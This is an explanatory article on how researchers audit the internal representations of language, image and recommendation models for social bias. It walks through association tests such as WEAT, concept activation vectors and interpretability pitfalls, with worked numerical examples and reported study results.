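# Auditing the internal representations of language and recommendation models for bias and harm

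## What does it mean for a model's internal representation to be biased?

A language model is a program that predicts text, and a recommender system is a program that picks which songs, podcasts, posts or products to show a person. Both turn words, people and items into lists of numbers, called vectors, and use arithmetic on those lists to produce their outputs. The numbers a model computes internally for an input, a person or an item are its representation of that thing. Engineers choose how long the list is, but training determines what each number stands for by adjusting the numbers to improve the model's predictions.

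A representation can therefore contain anything that helps prediction, including sensitive attributes, which are characteristics such as gender, race, age or political opinion on which unequal treatment is a concern. Auditors search representations for traces of these attributes and for stereotypes attached to them. For example, a football podcast has no gender, but its vector in a recommender can be closer to the vectors of male listeners than to those of female listeners, even if no one programmed a link between gender and football into the system.

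### How text becomes hidden states

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token in a table that holds one vector per token, often several thousand numbers long. That vector is the token's embedding, though the term can also mean any single vector that a system stores or outputs to represent a word, text, user or item. At this lookup stage, "nurse" has the same vector in every sentence.

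The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, the model gathers information for every position in the text from earlier positions, giving some a lot of weight and others almost none, and then runs a further calculation on each position alone. It adds the results to that position's vector and passes it to the next layer. The vector for one position at one layer is called a hidden state. A few layers up, the hidden state at "nurse" differs between "my brother is a nurse" and "my sister is a nurse" because it now includes information from the earlier words.

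After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. Given "The nurse said that", the model may assign "she" a higher probability than "he". An auditor can look for the source of that preference in the hidden states across the model's layers.

### How clicks become user and item vectors

Many recommenders use a latent factor model, which learns a vector for each user and each item and scores a match by the dot product of the two vectors or a similar function. The model can learn these vectors from a log of who played what, without any description of the users or items.

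Training starts from random vectors. For each podcast a user has played, the system nudges the user's and the podcast's vectors to raise their match score. For podcasts the user has not played, it nudges them to lower the score. After many millions of nudges, podcasts with overlapping audiences have vectors that point in similar directions, and so do users with overlapping tastes. Suppose nine in ten listeners of the football podcast are men, and these men share other habits. Their vectors are in roughly the same region, so the podcast's vector has to be there too for the podcast to score well with them. *Evaluation Framework for Understanding Sensitive Attribute Association Bias in Latent Factor Recommendation* (Beattie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) measured this pattern for sports podcasts at Spotify.

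"Close" has an exact meaning here. To get the dot product of two vectors, multiply them entry by entry and add up the results. Real systems use dozens or hundreds of entries, but two are enough to show the idea. Let the podcast be (4, 3), a male listener (3, 4) and a female listener (0, 5):

- podcast · man = 4×3 + 3×4 = 24
- podcast · woman = 4×0 + 3×5 = 15

The dot product grows when two vectors point in more similar directions, but it also grows when either one gets longer. Cosine similarity removes the effect of length by dividing the dot product by the lengths of both vectors. It runs from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (at right angles) to 1 (same direction). All three vectors above have length 5 (for example, √(4² + 3²) = 5), so the cosines are 24/25 = 0.96 for the man and 15/25 = 0.60 for the woman. A second podcast at (8, 6) would double both dot products but leave both cosines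 unchanged.

With thousands of listeners instead of two, the difference between the podcast vector's average cosine similarity to men's vectors and its average cosine similarity to women's vectors measures how strongly the podcast's vector is associated with gender.

### Association, stereotype, harm

A gap like that is a statistical association. Researchers often call it a bias straight away, and the word then covers three different things.

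An association may simply reflect the data. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) compared the gender lean of occupation words in word embeddings with women's actual share of each occupation in the United States. The two were closely correlated, and occupations with roughly equal numbers of men and women showed no measurable lean. Likewise, the football podcast's vector lies near men because men listen to it. A model needs such regularities. *AI biases as asymmetries* points out that embeddings are themselves a record of which words occur together and which do not. A training algorithm cannot separate the useful regularities from the objectionable ones, because the difference depends on social norms and does not appear in the data.

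A stereotype is a belief that people hold about a group, so whether a model's association matches one depends on what people believe. In *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) asked 80 Americans whether each of the 80 kinds of object in COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs, was stereotypically linked with men, with women or with neither. More than half of those asked saw a stereotype in only 13 of the objects, such as handbags for women and trucks for men. Nobody saw one in 18 of the objects, including keyboards, although earlier research had presented a model's tendency to wrongly add keyboards to photos of men as a case of stereotyping. Without asking people, an auditor can only guess whether a gendered vector reflects a stereotype.

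Harm is a further step, and it is usually divided into two kinds. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 146 papers on bias in language technology, sets them out. Allocative harm is giving a group less of something, such as job interviews, credit or exposure. Representational harm is depicting or encoding a group in a demeaning or stereotyped way, or failing to recognise that it exists. One association can contribute to both kinds. In an example from *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025), a system that ties "CEO" to men reinforces a belief about who can lead and can contribute to unfair hiring. In the podcast case, if an app did harm by filling women's home pages with "what women like", that harm would be representational. A woman who makes a football show and never reaches the female listeners who would enjoy it would suffer allocative harm,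 because she loses exposure.

Researchers disagree about what must happen before an association counts as representational harm. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) draw on the philosophical study of what people do by saying things. They separate a system's behaviour from its effects in the world and count only the effects as harm. On their account, an output does representational harm when it further entrenches a harmful social hierarchy, which can happen as soon as the system produces it, even if no reader's opinion changes. Wang and colleagues studied how people reacted to search results with planted errors, some of which fitted a stereotype (an oven wrongly detected in a photo of a woman). The stereotyped errors felt more harmful than the others, particularly to women, but had little immediate effect on anyone's beliefs,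 attitudes or behaviour. The same error could therefore count as a harm on the first account, but on the second as something that felt harmful and had few other consequences. On either account, a vector that never influences an output does no harm.

### Bias inside the model and bias in what it does

Auditors therefore need to keep track of where they measure bias. Intrinsic bias is measured in a model's representations, while extrinsic bias is measured in its outputs or decisions on a task. For the podcast, the intrinsic measure is the gap between the two average cosines. An extrinsic measure would be how often the app recommends the show to women who would like it, compared with men who would like it.

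The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic bias is separate from the one between explicit and implicit bias. Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025), in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, explain that the first describes where a bias resides and the second describes how openly it shows. A chatbot shows explicit bias if it agrees that women make bad managers, and implicit bias if it rejects that statement but keeps assigning management tasks to men. Both would be extrinsic because both appear in the output. Abramski and colleagues also note that intrinsic and extrinsic measures do not always correlate, so an internal audit may not show how biased a model's output is.

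### Why look inside at all?

Testing a model's outputs can miss bias, partly because a model can pass the obvious tests and fail less obvious ones. The best-known demonstration is by Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. They first gave GPT-4 existing bias tests. One question describes a Black person and a White person and asks which of them did not work hard enough to keep a job, without giving any information that could settle it. GPT-4 correctly answered 98% of ambiguous questions of this type by saying that it did not have enough information.

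They then adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how fast people pair social groups with good or bad words. A model has no comparable reaction time, so they give it two group labels and a shuffled list of words and ask it to write one of the labels after each word. The score is the share of the first label's words that fit the stereotype, plus the same share for the second label, minus 1. A score of 0 means no lean toward the stereotype, and 1 means that every pairing fits it. In one run, GPT-4 had to pair school subjects with "girl" or "boy". Five of the seven subjects it gave to "girl" were in the arts and humanities, and five of the seven it gave to "boy" were in science, mathematics or engineering, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another run, it wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, for a score of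 1.

Bai and colleagues used 33,600 prompts to test eight models for 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and found stereotyped associations for 19 of them. The two exceptions concerned Asian and Hispanic names. The bias on sexual orientation favoured gay people.

In a second test, each model wrote short profiles of two people, such as a Black and a White job candidate, and then recommended one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial one. An unbiased model would decide against the marginalised group half the time. The models did so more often, again for 19 of 21 stereotypes, though the effect was weaker than in the word test. The odds that GPT-4 made the discriminatory choice rose about 2.7-fold with each extra point of word association bias. The bias depended heavily on making the model compare two people. When the researchers asked about one person at a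 time, GPT-4 answered yes 91% of the time to a female student studying science. The researchers also built the decision tasks to mirror the word lists, which they concede may make the tasks less like real decisions.

All eight models date from early 2024 or before, but later studies have found the pattern too. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) used the same word test. The models showed no bias when asked directly, but on the test they paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender" in most cases. *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) found that models can also stereotype people by things they merely pass by. The researchers told nine models that someone had walked past, say, a cosmetics store, and asked for the person's likely gender. Concepts associated with women raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2% to 34.8%,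 although walking past a shop is not evidence of gender. Eight of the nine models were small, with three to eight billion parameters, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the largest systems.

These experiments all measure outputs, and on their own they support the case for better output tests. Bai and colleagues did compare their word test with an embedding-based measure. The two correlated only moderately from prompt to prompt (r = 0.36), and the word test predicted decisions better. They had no access to GPT-4's internals and used OpenAI's separate embedding models instead, but the word test also predicted decisions better on a small Llama model whose internals they could read. The output tests could not explain why larger models showed stronger associations or why forced comparisons brought out more bias, so Bai and colleagues offer only hypotheses. Testing those hypotheses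 requires white-box access, meaning access to a model's weights and internal states as well as its outputs.

The other reason to examine a model's representations is that other systems can reuse them. A company may train podcast vectors for one recommender and then feed them into a ranking system, search tool or advertising model that another team runs. Beattie and colleagues warn that each of these systems can repeat and amplify an association in the vectors. The second team may never see the listening data and may not know that the vectors encode gender. Checking the vectors before they are reused could alert that team to the problem, but testing the first recommender's outputs would not.

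Researchers can easily rely too heavily on the reuse argument. Blodgett and colleagues found that papers on embeddings were especially likely to cite downstream harms, such as biased résumé screening, as motivation without measuring them. Of the 146 papers in their survey, 30 gave allocative harm as a motivation and only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

### What the numbers leave out

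An internal audit can show that a podcast's vector lies nearer to men than to women, and by how much. It cannot show whether anyone regards the link as a stereotype, or whether the result insults or disadvantages anybody. Answering those questions takes surveys and experiments with people, such as the ones Wang and colleagues ran. The audit also does not show whether the system uses the association. Removing the association is not necessarily an improvement, because, as Bai and colleagues point out, a model with no associations at all might be unable to recognise a stereotype.

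The same vector for a football podcast can lead to different recommendations for different women. A woman who plays a lot of football shows has a vector shaped by what she plays, so it will be close to the podcast's vector wherever the average woman's vector is, and the app will recommend the podcast to her. A woman who joined yesterday has given the system almost no data, and if it substitutes what women play on average, she may never see the podcast. An auditor who wants to know whether new female users are losing out therefore has to look at what the app shows them.

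## Why are these models harder to audit than image classifiers?

Researchers developed many of the tools for looking inside neural networks on image classifiers, which choose a label for a picture from a fixed list. Image classifiers are easier to audit because anyone can look at the input, each pixel can change by a tiny amount, and a wrong label counts as an error. With a language model, an auditor can't change words by tiny amounts or check a reply against a fixed list of right answers. A recommender may represent a podcast only by an ID number, which doesn't describe its content.

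### What an auditor can do with an image classifier

An image classifier passes a picture through layers of units, also called neurons. Each unit computes a number, its activation, for each region of the picture. Researchers use feature visualisation to find out what a unit responds to, by building a picture that activates it strongly. As *Feature Visualization* (2017) explains, the researcher starts from random noise, calculates how a small change in each pixel would alter the unit's activation, adjusts all the pixels slightly to increase it, and repeats.

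A picture optimised only to activate a unit fills with fine patterns that never occur in photographs. Researchers therefore penalise sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, or shift and rotate the picture slightly at each step. The finished picture may then show fur, or several kinds of ball. Searching a collection of photographs for the ones that activate the unit most is simpler, but this cannot separate what the unit responds to from whatever tends to appear next to it.

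*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to name units automatically. It uses several image collections in which labels mark the pixels that show each concept, from colours and textures to lamps and kitchens. For each unit, Bau and colleagues selected the regions where its activation was in its top 0.5% and measured their overlap with the regions labelled for each concept. The score is the area in both, divided by the area in either. If a unit's regions cover 100 pixels, lamps cover 80, and 60 pixels are in both, the score is 60 / (100 + 80 − 60) = 0.5. Bau and colleagues added up the areas over the whole dataset before dividing, and called a unit a detector for a concept if it scored above 0.04, which is a low threshold.

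Human raters also checked the automatic names. Among the units that people could interpret in one network's last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic names, compared with 91% of human-written names. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic names. A unit can only get a name that is in the dataset, and none of the dataset's six label categories is for gender or race.

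Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) lets the auditor supply the concept. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, start with a set of pictures that show the concept, such as women, and a set of random pictures. They run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets, and the direction perpendicular to its boundary is the concept activation vector, v. For each picture x of a class such as "apron", they then calculate how the network's score for "apron" would change if the activations moved a tiny step along v:

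S(x) = ∇h(x) · v

Here ∇h(x) lists how fast the class score rises with each activation. With only two activations, ∇h(x) might be (2, −1) and v might be (0.6, 0.8). Then S(x) = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a step towards the concept raises the score for "apron". The TCAV score is the share of apron pictures for which S(x) is positive.

Even a random set of pictures yields a vector. To guard against meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues repeat the training with new random pictures, typically 500 times, and reject a concept if its scores do not differ reliably from 0.5.

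"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" applied TCAV to two widely used image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. The "female" concept was highly relevant to the label "apron". The label "ping-pong ball" was sensitive to a particular race, as earlier researchers had suspected from looking at examples, and this influence grew stronger in layers closer to the output. Neither gender nor race was among the labels the networks had learned to predict. TCAV measures how a concept affects the class score, so it gives some evidence of how the network uses an association, which a difference between average cosine similarities does not.

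Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV on a task where they could check its answers. They trained networks on photographs with captions written into them, such as "cab" under a picture of a cab, then removed the captions to see how much each network had relied on them. The TCAV scores closely matched these results. Fifty people looked instead at saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a prediction. They correctly judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

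Network Dissection and TCAV date from 2017, while the core idea of feature visualisation goes back to 2009. Researchers have since raised doubts about some of this work, even for images. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), for example, questioned the reliability of feature visualisations.

### Association tests on images

By 2020, leading image models could learn from pictures without any labels. Steed and Caliskan (2021) tested two of them in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*. iGPT learns to predict the next pixel in a picture, much as a language model predicts the next token, while SimCLRv2 learns to recognise altered copies of the same picture. Both had trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs from the web.

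Steed and Caliskan adapted an association test, which measures whether one set of vectors lies closer to one attribute group than another set does. To test the link between gender and careers, they collected pictures of men, women, career settings and family settings. They scored each picture of a person by subtracting its average cosine similarity to the family pictures from its average cosine similarity to the career pictures. The effect size is the difference between the men's and women's average scores, in standard deviations. To see whether chance could explain the difference, they reshuffled the pictures of people between the two groups and recalculated.

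Eight of the 15 tests modelled on psychologists' Implicit Association Tests showed a significant bias in at least one of the two models. Six of those eight appear below, with an asterisk where p < 0.05.

| Association | iGPT | SimCLRv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers with pleasant things, insects with unpleasant | 0.34 | 1.69* |
| Men with career, women with family | 0.62* | 0.74* |
| Men with science, women with liberal arts | 0.44* | −0.10 |
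| White people with tools, Black people with weapons | 0.86 | 1.38* |
| Light skin with pleasant things, dark skin with unpleasant | 1.26* | −0.19 |
| Thin people with pleasant things, fat people with unpleasant | 1.67* | −0.30 |

The two models learned from the same photographs, but their effects point in opposite directions on half of these rows, so the biases cannot come from the data alone. The results also depend on the test pictures. With six pictures per group, neither model significantly associated White people with pleasant things, and the effects pointed the other way. When Steed and Caliskan used 40 pictures per group, iGPT showed a strong association (1.16).

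They also looked for bias in iGPT's output. They cropped ten portraits of artificial faces below the neck and had the model complete each one eight times. It produced a bikini or low-cut top in 52.5% of the completions for women, and a suit or other career clothing in 42.5% of those for men. This was a small case study, but it showed stereotypes in the output of a model trained without labels.

### Text cannot change in small steps

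Feature visualisation depends on changing the input gradually. In *What does BERT dream of?*, Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) tried to build sentences that would activate chosen neurons in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They point out that a pixel can fade from green to red, but there is nothing between the words "green" and "red". A researcher could instead adjust the token embeddings, which are numbers, but would usually end up with a vector that isn't close to any real token's embedding.

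Bäuerle and Wexler fed BERT a weighted mixture of tokens and gradually forced the mixture towards a single token. *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) had already reported some success with this method on a smaller model. With BERT, it worked for some neurons and failed for others, even when Bäuerle and Wexler allowed only one word to change.

Individual cases show why a search for the word that most activates a neuron can fail. For one neuron, the best word for the gap was "hands", but the procedure gave it a very low weight early on and could not raise it again. It was left with three word fragments, none of which activated the neuron strongly. Another neuron responded strongly to "for" but much less to the words with the most similar embeddings. When only one word activates a neuron strongly, a search that moves gradually towards higher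 activation has nothing to guide it to that word.

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, had more success by using real tokens throughout. They borrowed a search method from research on prompts that make chatbots break their safety rules. At each step, the method uses gradients to estimate which token swaps might raise the activation, tries some of them, and keeps the best results. Searching for high activation alone tends to produce gibberish, so they kept eight prompts at a time, each with a different balance between activation and fluency.

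One neuron in Pythia-12B, an open language model, responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo" and the misspelling "exmaple". Someone searching ordinary text might need an enormous amount of it to find the misspelling. Searching instead for prompts that strongly activate the neuron can give inconsistent results. Across 60 runs from different random prompts, the highest activation reached ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Below about 5, the neuron also responded to many things unrelated to examples, so a single unlucky run could have suggested the wrong meaning.

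*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) improved on this method. It studied Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and targeted the features of sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a dense vector as a few active units, called features, from a large dictionary. ADAPT grows several families of prompts token by token, then refines them with swaps, keeping the families distinct so that they do not all converge on the same mediocre solution. On 486 features, it reached a higher activation than Thompson and colleagues' method 78.6% of the time. Three raters, one of them an author, also found its prompts easier to interpret than those of the basic swapping method.

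Each search took about 80 seconds on a single graphics processor, so this obstacle is much smaller than it was in 2020, but it remains. Cardoso and colleagues found that the gradient estimates are noisy. Tokens that the estimate ranked low improved the prompt almost as often as tokens it ranked high, although the largest gains came mostly from top-ranked tokens. The basic swapping method could also produce quite different results from the same starting prompt. Their examples concern features for subjects such as Marvel films and magnets, so it is unclear whether the method would bring out a stereotype as readily.

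### A word has no single vector

The hidden state at "nurse" depends on the words before it (Section 1), so an auditor who wants to know whether a model associates nurses with women has to decide in which contexts to measure that state.

The information a hidden state can contain also depends on its position in the text. In "The nurse is my brother", a model that reads from left to right computes the hidden state at "nurse" before it reaches "brother", the word that indicates the nurse's gender, so that hidden state can only reflect a guess about gender.

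Auditors also have to choose which layers to examine. Thompson and colleagues checked which tokens mattered most to three of the neurons they studied. A neuron in layer 2 responded mainly to tokens near the end of the prompt, while neurons in layers 12 and 17 responded to earlier context. An auditor searching for a gendered neuron could miss it by looking at the wrong layer or the wrong word.

Steed and Caliskan describe several ways that researchers have adapted association tests to this problem. Some put a word in a bland sentence, such as "This is a nurse", and use either the vector for the whole sentence or the vector for the word within it. Others average the word's vectors from many randomly chosen sentences. Averaging makes the result less dependent on any one sentence, but it can hide a stereotype that appears only in some contexts, such as stories about hospitals.

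Images pose a similar difficulty because no single pixel can stand for a concept such as "love" the way a word can. Steed and Caliskan therefore had to combine the vectors from across each picture before making any comparisons.

### An apparent meaning can vanish on another dataset

An auditor who has chosen a position and a layer may find a unit whose strongest examples all seem to be about women. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) shows how easily it can be wrong to conclude that the unit stands for women.

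"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" examines which sentences most activate neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. In a set of questions from the website Quora, these sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they described events on particular dates, such as an air battle on 15 September 1940. In a collection of novels, they described people taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. Anyone who had used only one of these datasets would have seen a clear pattern and probably stopped looking.

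To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues used about 625,000 sentences from four datasets. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set came from a neuron, a random direction in the vector space or a random draw. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons and 82% of those from random directions, but in only 14% of the random draws. The patterns were real but changed with the data, and each neuron showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

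A direction in BERT's vector space can seem meaningful when it isn't, partly because BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors and each dataset occupies its own region of the space. The sentences furthest along almost any direction are therefore likely to be close together, and so to have something in common even if the direction means nothing. Bolukbasi and colleagues found some directions that keep their meaning across datasets. They advise testing every interpretation on several datasets, and warn that using an unchecked direction to measure or remove bias could have unintended effects.

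Bau and colleagues had earlier replaced the 256 units in one layer of an image classifier with random mixtures of those units, using a rotation that loses no information. The number of distinct concepts with their own detector fell by 80%, so single units in that network matched concepts better than random mixtures did, which was apparently not true of BERT's neurons. The comparison is rough, because Bau and colleagues counted matches with a fixed set of labels, while Bolukbasi and colleagues accepted any pattern that people noticed.

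Image units can also respond to several things at once, such as one in *Feature Visualization* that responds to cats, foxes and cars. But a person can often see such a mixture in a handful of generated pictures, whereas the researchers found the mixture in neuron 221 only when they changed datasets. This is one reason researchers have moved from neurons to sparse autoencoder features. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for building prompts that activate chosen features, describes these features as more precise targets because each ideally corresponds to a single concept.

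### Generated text has no fixed list of classes

TCAV needs a class score, such as the score for "apron". Researchers who adapted it to text mostly avoided open-ended output by choosing models that sort text into two classes. *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors* (2022) applied TCAV to an abusive-language detector built on RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. The researchers defined concepts with small sets of hand-picked texts and measured how sensitive the detector was to explicit and implicit racism related to COVID. For each concept, they averaged the representations of randomly chosen examples, and repeated this to get many vectors, instead of training a linear classifier. *Towards Procedural Fairness* (2022) used the same approach to study how a toxic-language detector uses information about sentiment.

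The original TCAV score measures only how often a concept raises the class score, so a concept that raises it very slightly for every text would get the maximum of 1. *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships* (2023) therefore added a measure of how much the concept raises the class score. This matters to auditors because a detector whose score rises slightly whenever a text mentions a minority group is less worrying than one whose classification changes.

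A chatbot has no "abusive" or "not abusive" score to track. It does have a score for every possible next token, so an auditor could apply the same calculation to the difference between the scores for "she" and "he" after "The nurse said that". But the calculation would miss the stereotype if the model expressed it another way, such as by avoiding pronouns and then describing the nurse as a devoted mother.

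Researchers can make the output countable, as Bai and colleagues did by having models attach one of two labels to each word, but users do not normally talk to chatbots that way. When models reply freely, someone has to decide which replies count as biased. Steed and Caliskan faced the same task when they classified the clothes in iGPT's image completions, so the difficulty comes from open-ended generation and applies to images as much as to text.

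### A recommender's item may be only an ID number

The input to a latent factor model can be even harder to interpret than text. For the football podcast, it might be the ID number 48213, which the system uses to look up a vector. Number 48214 might be a gardening show, so changing the input slightly isn't a useful test. An auditor would also learn nothing from a visualisation that consisted of an ID number.

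The auditor can look up a podcast's title and listen to an episode, but neither is used to compute its vector, so two football shows with almost identical content can have very different vectors if one has a mostly male audience and the other does not. Listing the podcasts with the highest values on one entry of the vector can help, but it carries the same risk as listing BERT's top sentences, because a pattern may reflect what is in the catalogue. The scale of the vectors can also be arbitrary, which makes such lists even harder to trust. Recommenders that also use descriptions, audio or pictures give the auditor more evidence.

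Concept activation vectors are less affected by this than feature visualisation is, because they need labelled examples but not a readable input. *Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems* (2022) adapted them to recommenders to capture "soft attributes", subjective descriptions such as "funny" that users may understand differently. An auditor could use the same idea for gender by training a linear classifier on the vectors of users who have stated theirs.

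However, auditors need a source of labels, and recommender data have no ready-made pairs like "he" and "she". Outside auditors often have access to neither the vectors nor the users' details.

### Where text is easier, and where images are just as hard

Text is easy to edit, which is a great advantage when studying discrimination. To compare how a model treats Black and White job applicants, an auditor can replace "Emily" with "Lakisha" in an application and change nothing else. This creates a counterfactual pair, two inputs meant to differ only in the sensitive attribute. The match is imperfect because a name can also suggest age or social class, but auditors can produce thousands of such pairs with almost no effort.

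It is hard to change a face's apparent race without also changing the hair, the lighting or the apparent age. Steed and Caliskan used separate photographs instead of editing faces, and tried to make them comparable. They collected around five pictures for each word in their tests and preferred plain backgrounds, so that one odd photograph would not decide the result. Some concepts are hard to represent in pictures. An image search for "pleasantness" returned mostly cartoons and pictures of the word itself.

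Auditors can use concept vectors to edit a text model's internal representation, in addition to editing the words. Bäuerle and Wexler shifted BERT's activations for a pronoun along a direction that separated "he" from "she", then searched for a sentence that would produce the altered activations. In one case, a possessive elsewhere in the sentence also changed gender, although they had not changed its activations. They found no stronger signs of bias, such as "baseball" being replaced by something the model treats as more feminine. They also say the results were neither fully reproducible nor predictable.

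The contrast with image classifiers has also weakened because many image models now work with language. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million pictures and their captions to place each picture's vector near the vector of its caption. Users can classify pictures with any labels they write, so an auditor of CLIP has no fixed list of classes, and the result depends on which labels the auditor chooses.

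*Markedness in Visual Semantic AI* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022) tested CLIP on FairFace, a set of face photographs labeled by perceived race, gender and age. CLIP ranked the label "a photo of a person" against labels that named a race or ethnicity. It ranked "person" highest for 47.9% of White people, but for at most 5.0% of Black, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Indian and Latino people. When the alternatives were gender labels, it ranked "person" highest for 26.7% of men and 15.2% of women.

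CLIP's vectors for pictures of women were also more similar to one another (an average cosine of 0.592) than its vectors for pictures of men (0.566), which Wolfe and Caliskan interpret as CLIP giving more weight to what women have in common. This gap is small, and much harder to recognise as unequal treatment than the difference in labels. Even in the race test, no label was exactly wrong. A photograph of a Black woman is a photograph of a person, and the bias shows only in how often CLIP prefers the other description.

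In *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) checked whose faces four CLIP-based models retrieved for 374 words, from occupations to terms for criminals. A search for "terrorist" returned mostly Middle Eastern men. One model, OpenCLIP, linked "homemaker" to women, and to Indian women far more than to other women. A test of gender alone would have missed that difference between groups of women. Reducing a model's gender bias could make its racial bias significantly worse.

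The researchers found similar stereotypes in a large dataset of pictures and captions used to train such models. They generated some of their candidate words with GPT-3.5, and acknowledge that the final list leans towards Western concerns. They could miss a stereotype familiar mainly in Nigeria or Indonesia because nobody thought to include the word for it.

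## How do association tests measure stereotypes in embeddings?

Steed and Caliskan adapted their image test from the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) introduced in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They modelled WEAT on the Implicit Association Test from psychology and designed it for static word embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every sentence.

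### The test step by step

WEAT needs four lists of words. Two are target sets of equal size, X and Y, such as male names and female names. The other two are attribute sets, A and B, such as career words and family words. Each target word w gets a score, which is its average cosine similarity to the words in A minus its average cosine similarity to the words in B:

s(w, A, B) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b)

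A positive score means that w lies closer to A. The effect size, d, is the difference between the average scores of X and Y, divided by the standard deviation of all the targets' scores:

d = (mean score in X − mean score in Y) / standard deviation of scores in X and Y together

For a small example, let A contain one career word at (1, 0) and B one family word at (0, 1). X contains two male names and Y two female names. All the vectors have length 1, so the cosine between a name and a word is one entry of the name's vector.

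| Name | Vector | Cosine to A | Cosine to B | Score s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, first | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| X, second | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Y, first | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| Y, second | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.28 | 0.96 | −0.68 |

The average score is 0.44 for the male names and −0.44 for the female names, a difference of 0.88. The sample standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.58, so d = 0.88 / 0.58 ≈ 1.52. By a common rule of thumb, 0.8 is already a large effect. (Dividing by n instead of n − 1 in the standard deviation would give 1.76. The choice matters little with longer lists.)

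A permutation test then estimates how easily chance could produce such a result. It pools the four names, divides them into two pairs in every possible way, and subtracts the second pair's total score from the first's. The six possible splits give 1.76, 0.96, 0, 0, −0.96 and −1.76. The real split gives 1.76, the highest value. The p-value is the share of splits with a value at least as high as the real one's, so here it is 1/6, or about 0.17. With two words in each set, p can't fall below 1/6, so no result could be statistically significant, however large its effect size. With eight words in each set there are 12,870 splits, and p can fall below 0.0001.

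The p-value applies only to the words tested, so it doesn't show that another list of male and female names would give the same result. It also isn't calculated from a sample of people.

### What the test found in word embeddings

Caliskan and colleagues ran WEAT on GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. They took their word lists from published psychology studies so they could compare the embeddings' associations with people's. They found the expected association in every test. The table shows eight of their ten results, with p-values rounded up.

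| Association | WEAT effect size | p | Effect size in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers with pleasant words, insects with unpleasant | 1.50 | 10⁻⁷ | 1.35 |
| Musical instruments with pleasant words, weapons with unpleasant | 1.53 | 10⁻⁷ | 1.66 |
| European American names with pleasant words, African American names with unpleasant | 1.41 | 10⁻⁸ | 1.17 |
| Male names with career, female names with family | 1.81 | 10⁻³ | 0.72 |
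| Maths with male terms, arts with female terms | 1.06 | 0.018 | 0.82 |
| Science with male terms, arts with female terms | 1.24 | 10⁻² | 1.47 |
| Mental illness with "temporary" words, physical illness with "permanent" | 1.38 | 10⁻² | 1.01 |
| Young people's names with pleasant words, old people's with unpleasant | 1.21 | 10⁻² | 1.42 |

The effect sizes in the last two columns measure different things. In the psychology studies, d describes differences in people's reaction times, while in WEAT it describes differences between words. The 1.81 for careers and families therefore doesn't mean that GloVe is more than twice as sexist as people.

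The other two tests used names from a field experiment in which the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers nearly 5,000 résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. Candidates with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview offer. In GloVe, those names were also closer to pleasant words (d = 1.50 with one list of pleasant and unpleasant words and 1.28 with another). This fits the idea that employers and embeddings share an association, but it can't show what caused the employers' decisions.

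Caliskan and colleagues also scored single words by their association with male and female terms. Across 50 occupations, these scores correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of American workers in each occupation who were women.

### A direction for gender

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, looked for a gender direction in word2vec vectors trained on Google News instead of comparing sets of words. Subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" gives an attribute direction, a direction along which two groups differ. A single pair gives a noisy estimate because words have other meanings ("man" is also an exclamation, as in "oh man!"). They therefore took ten pairs, such as she–he, daughter–son and Mary–John, and calculated the single direction that best summed up the ten differences, known as their first principal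 component. This direction accounted for most of the variation among the differences.

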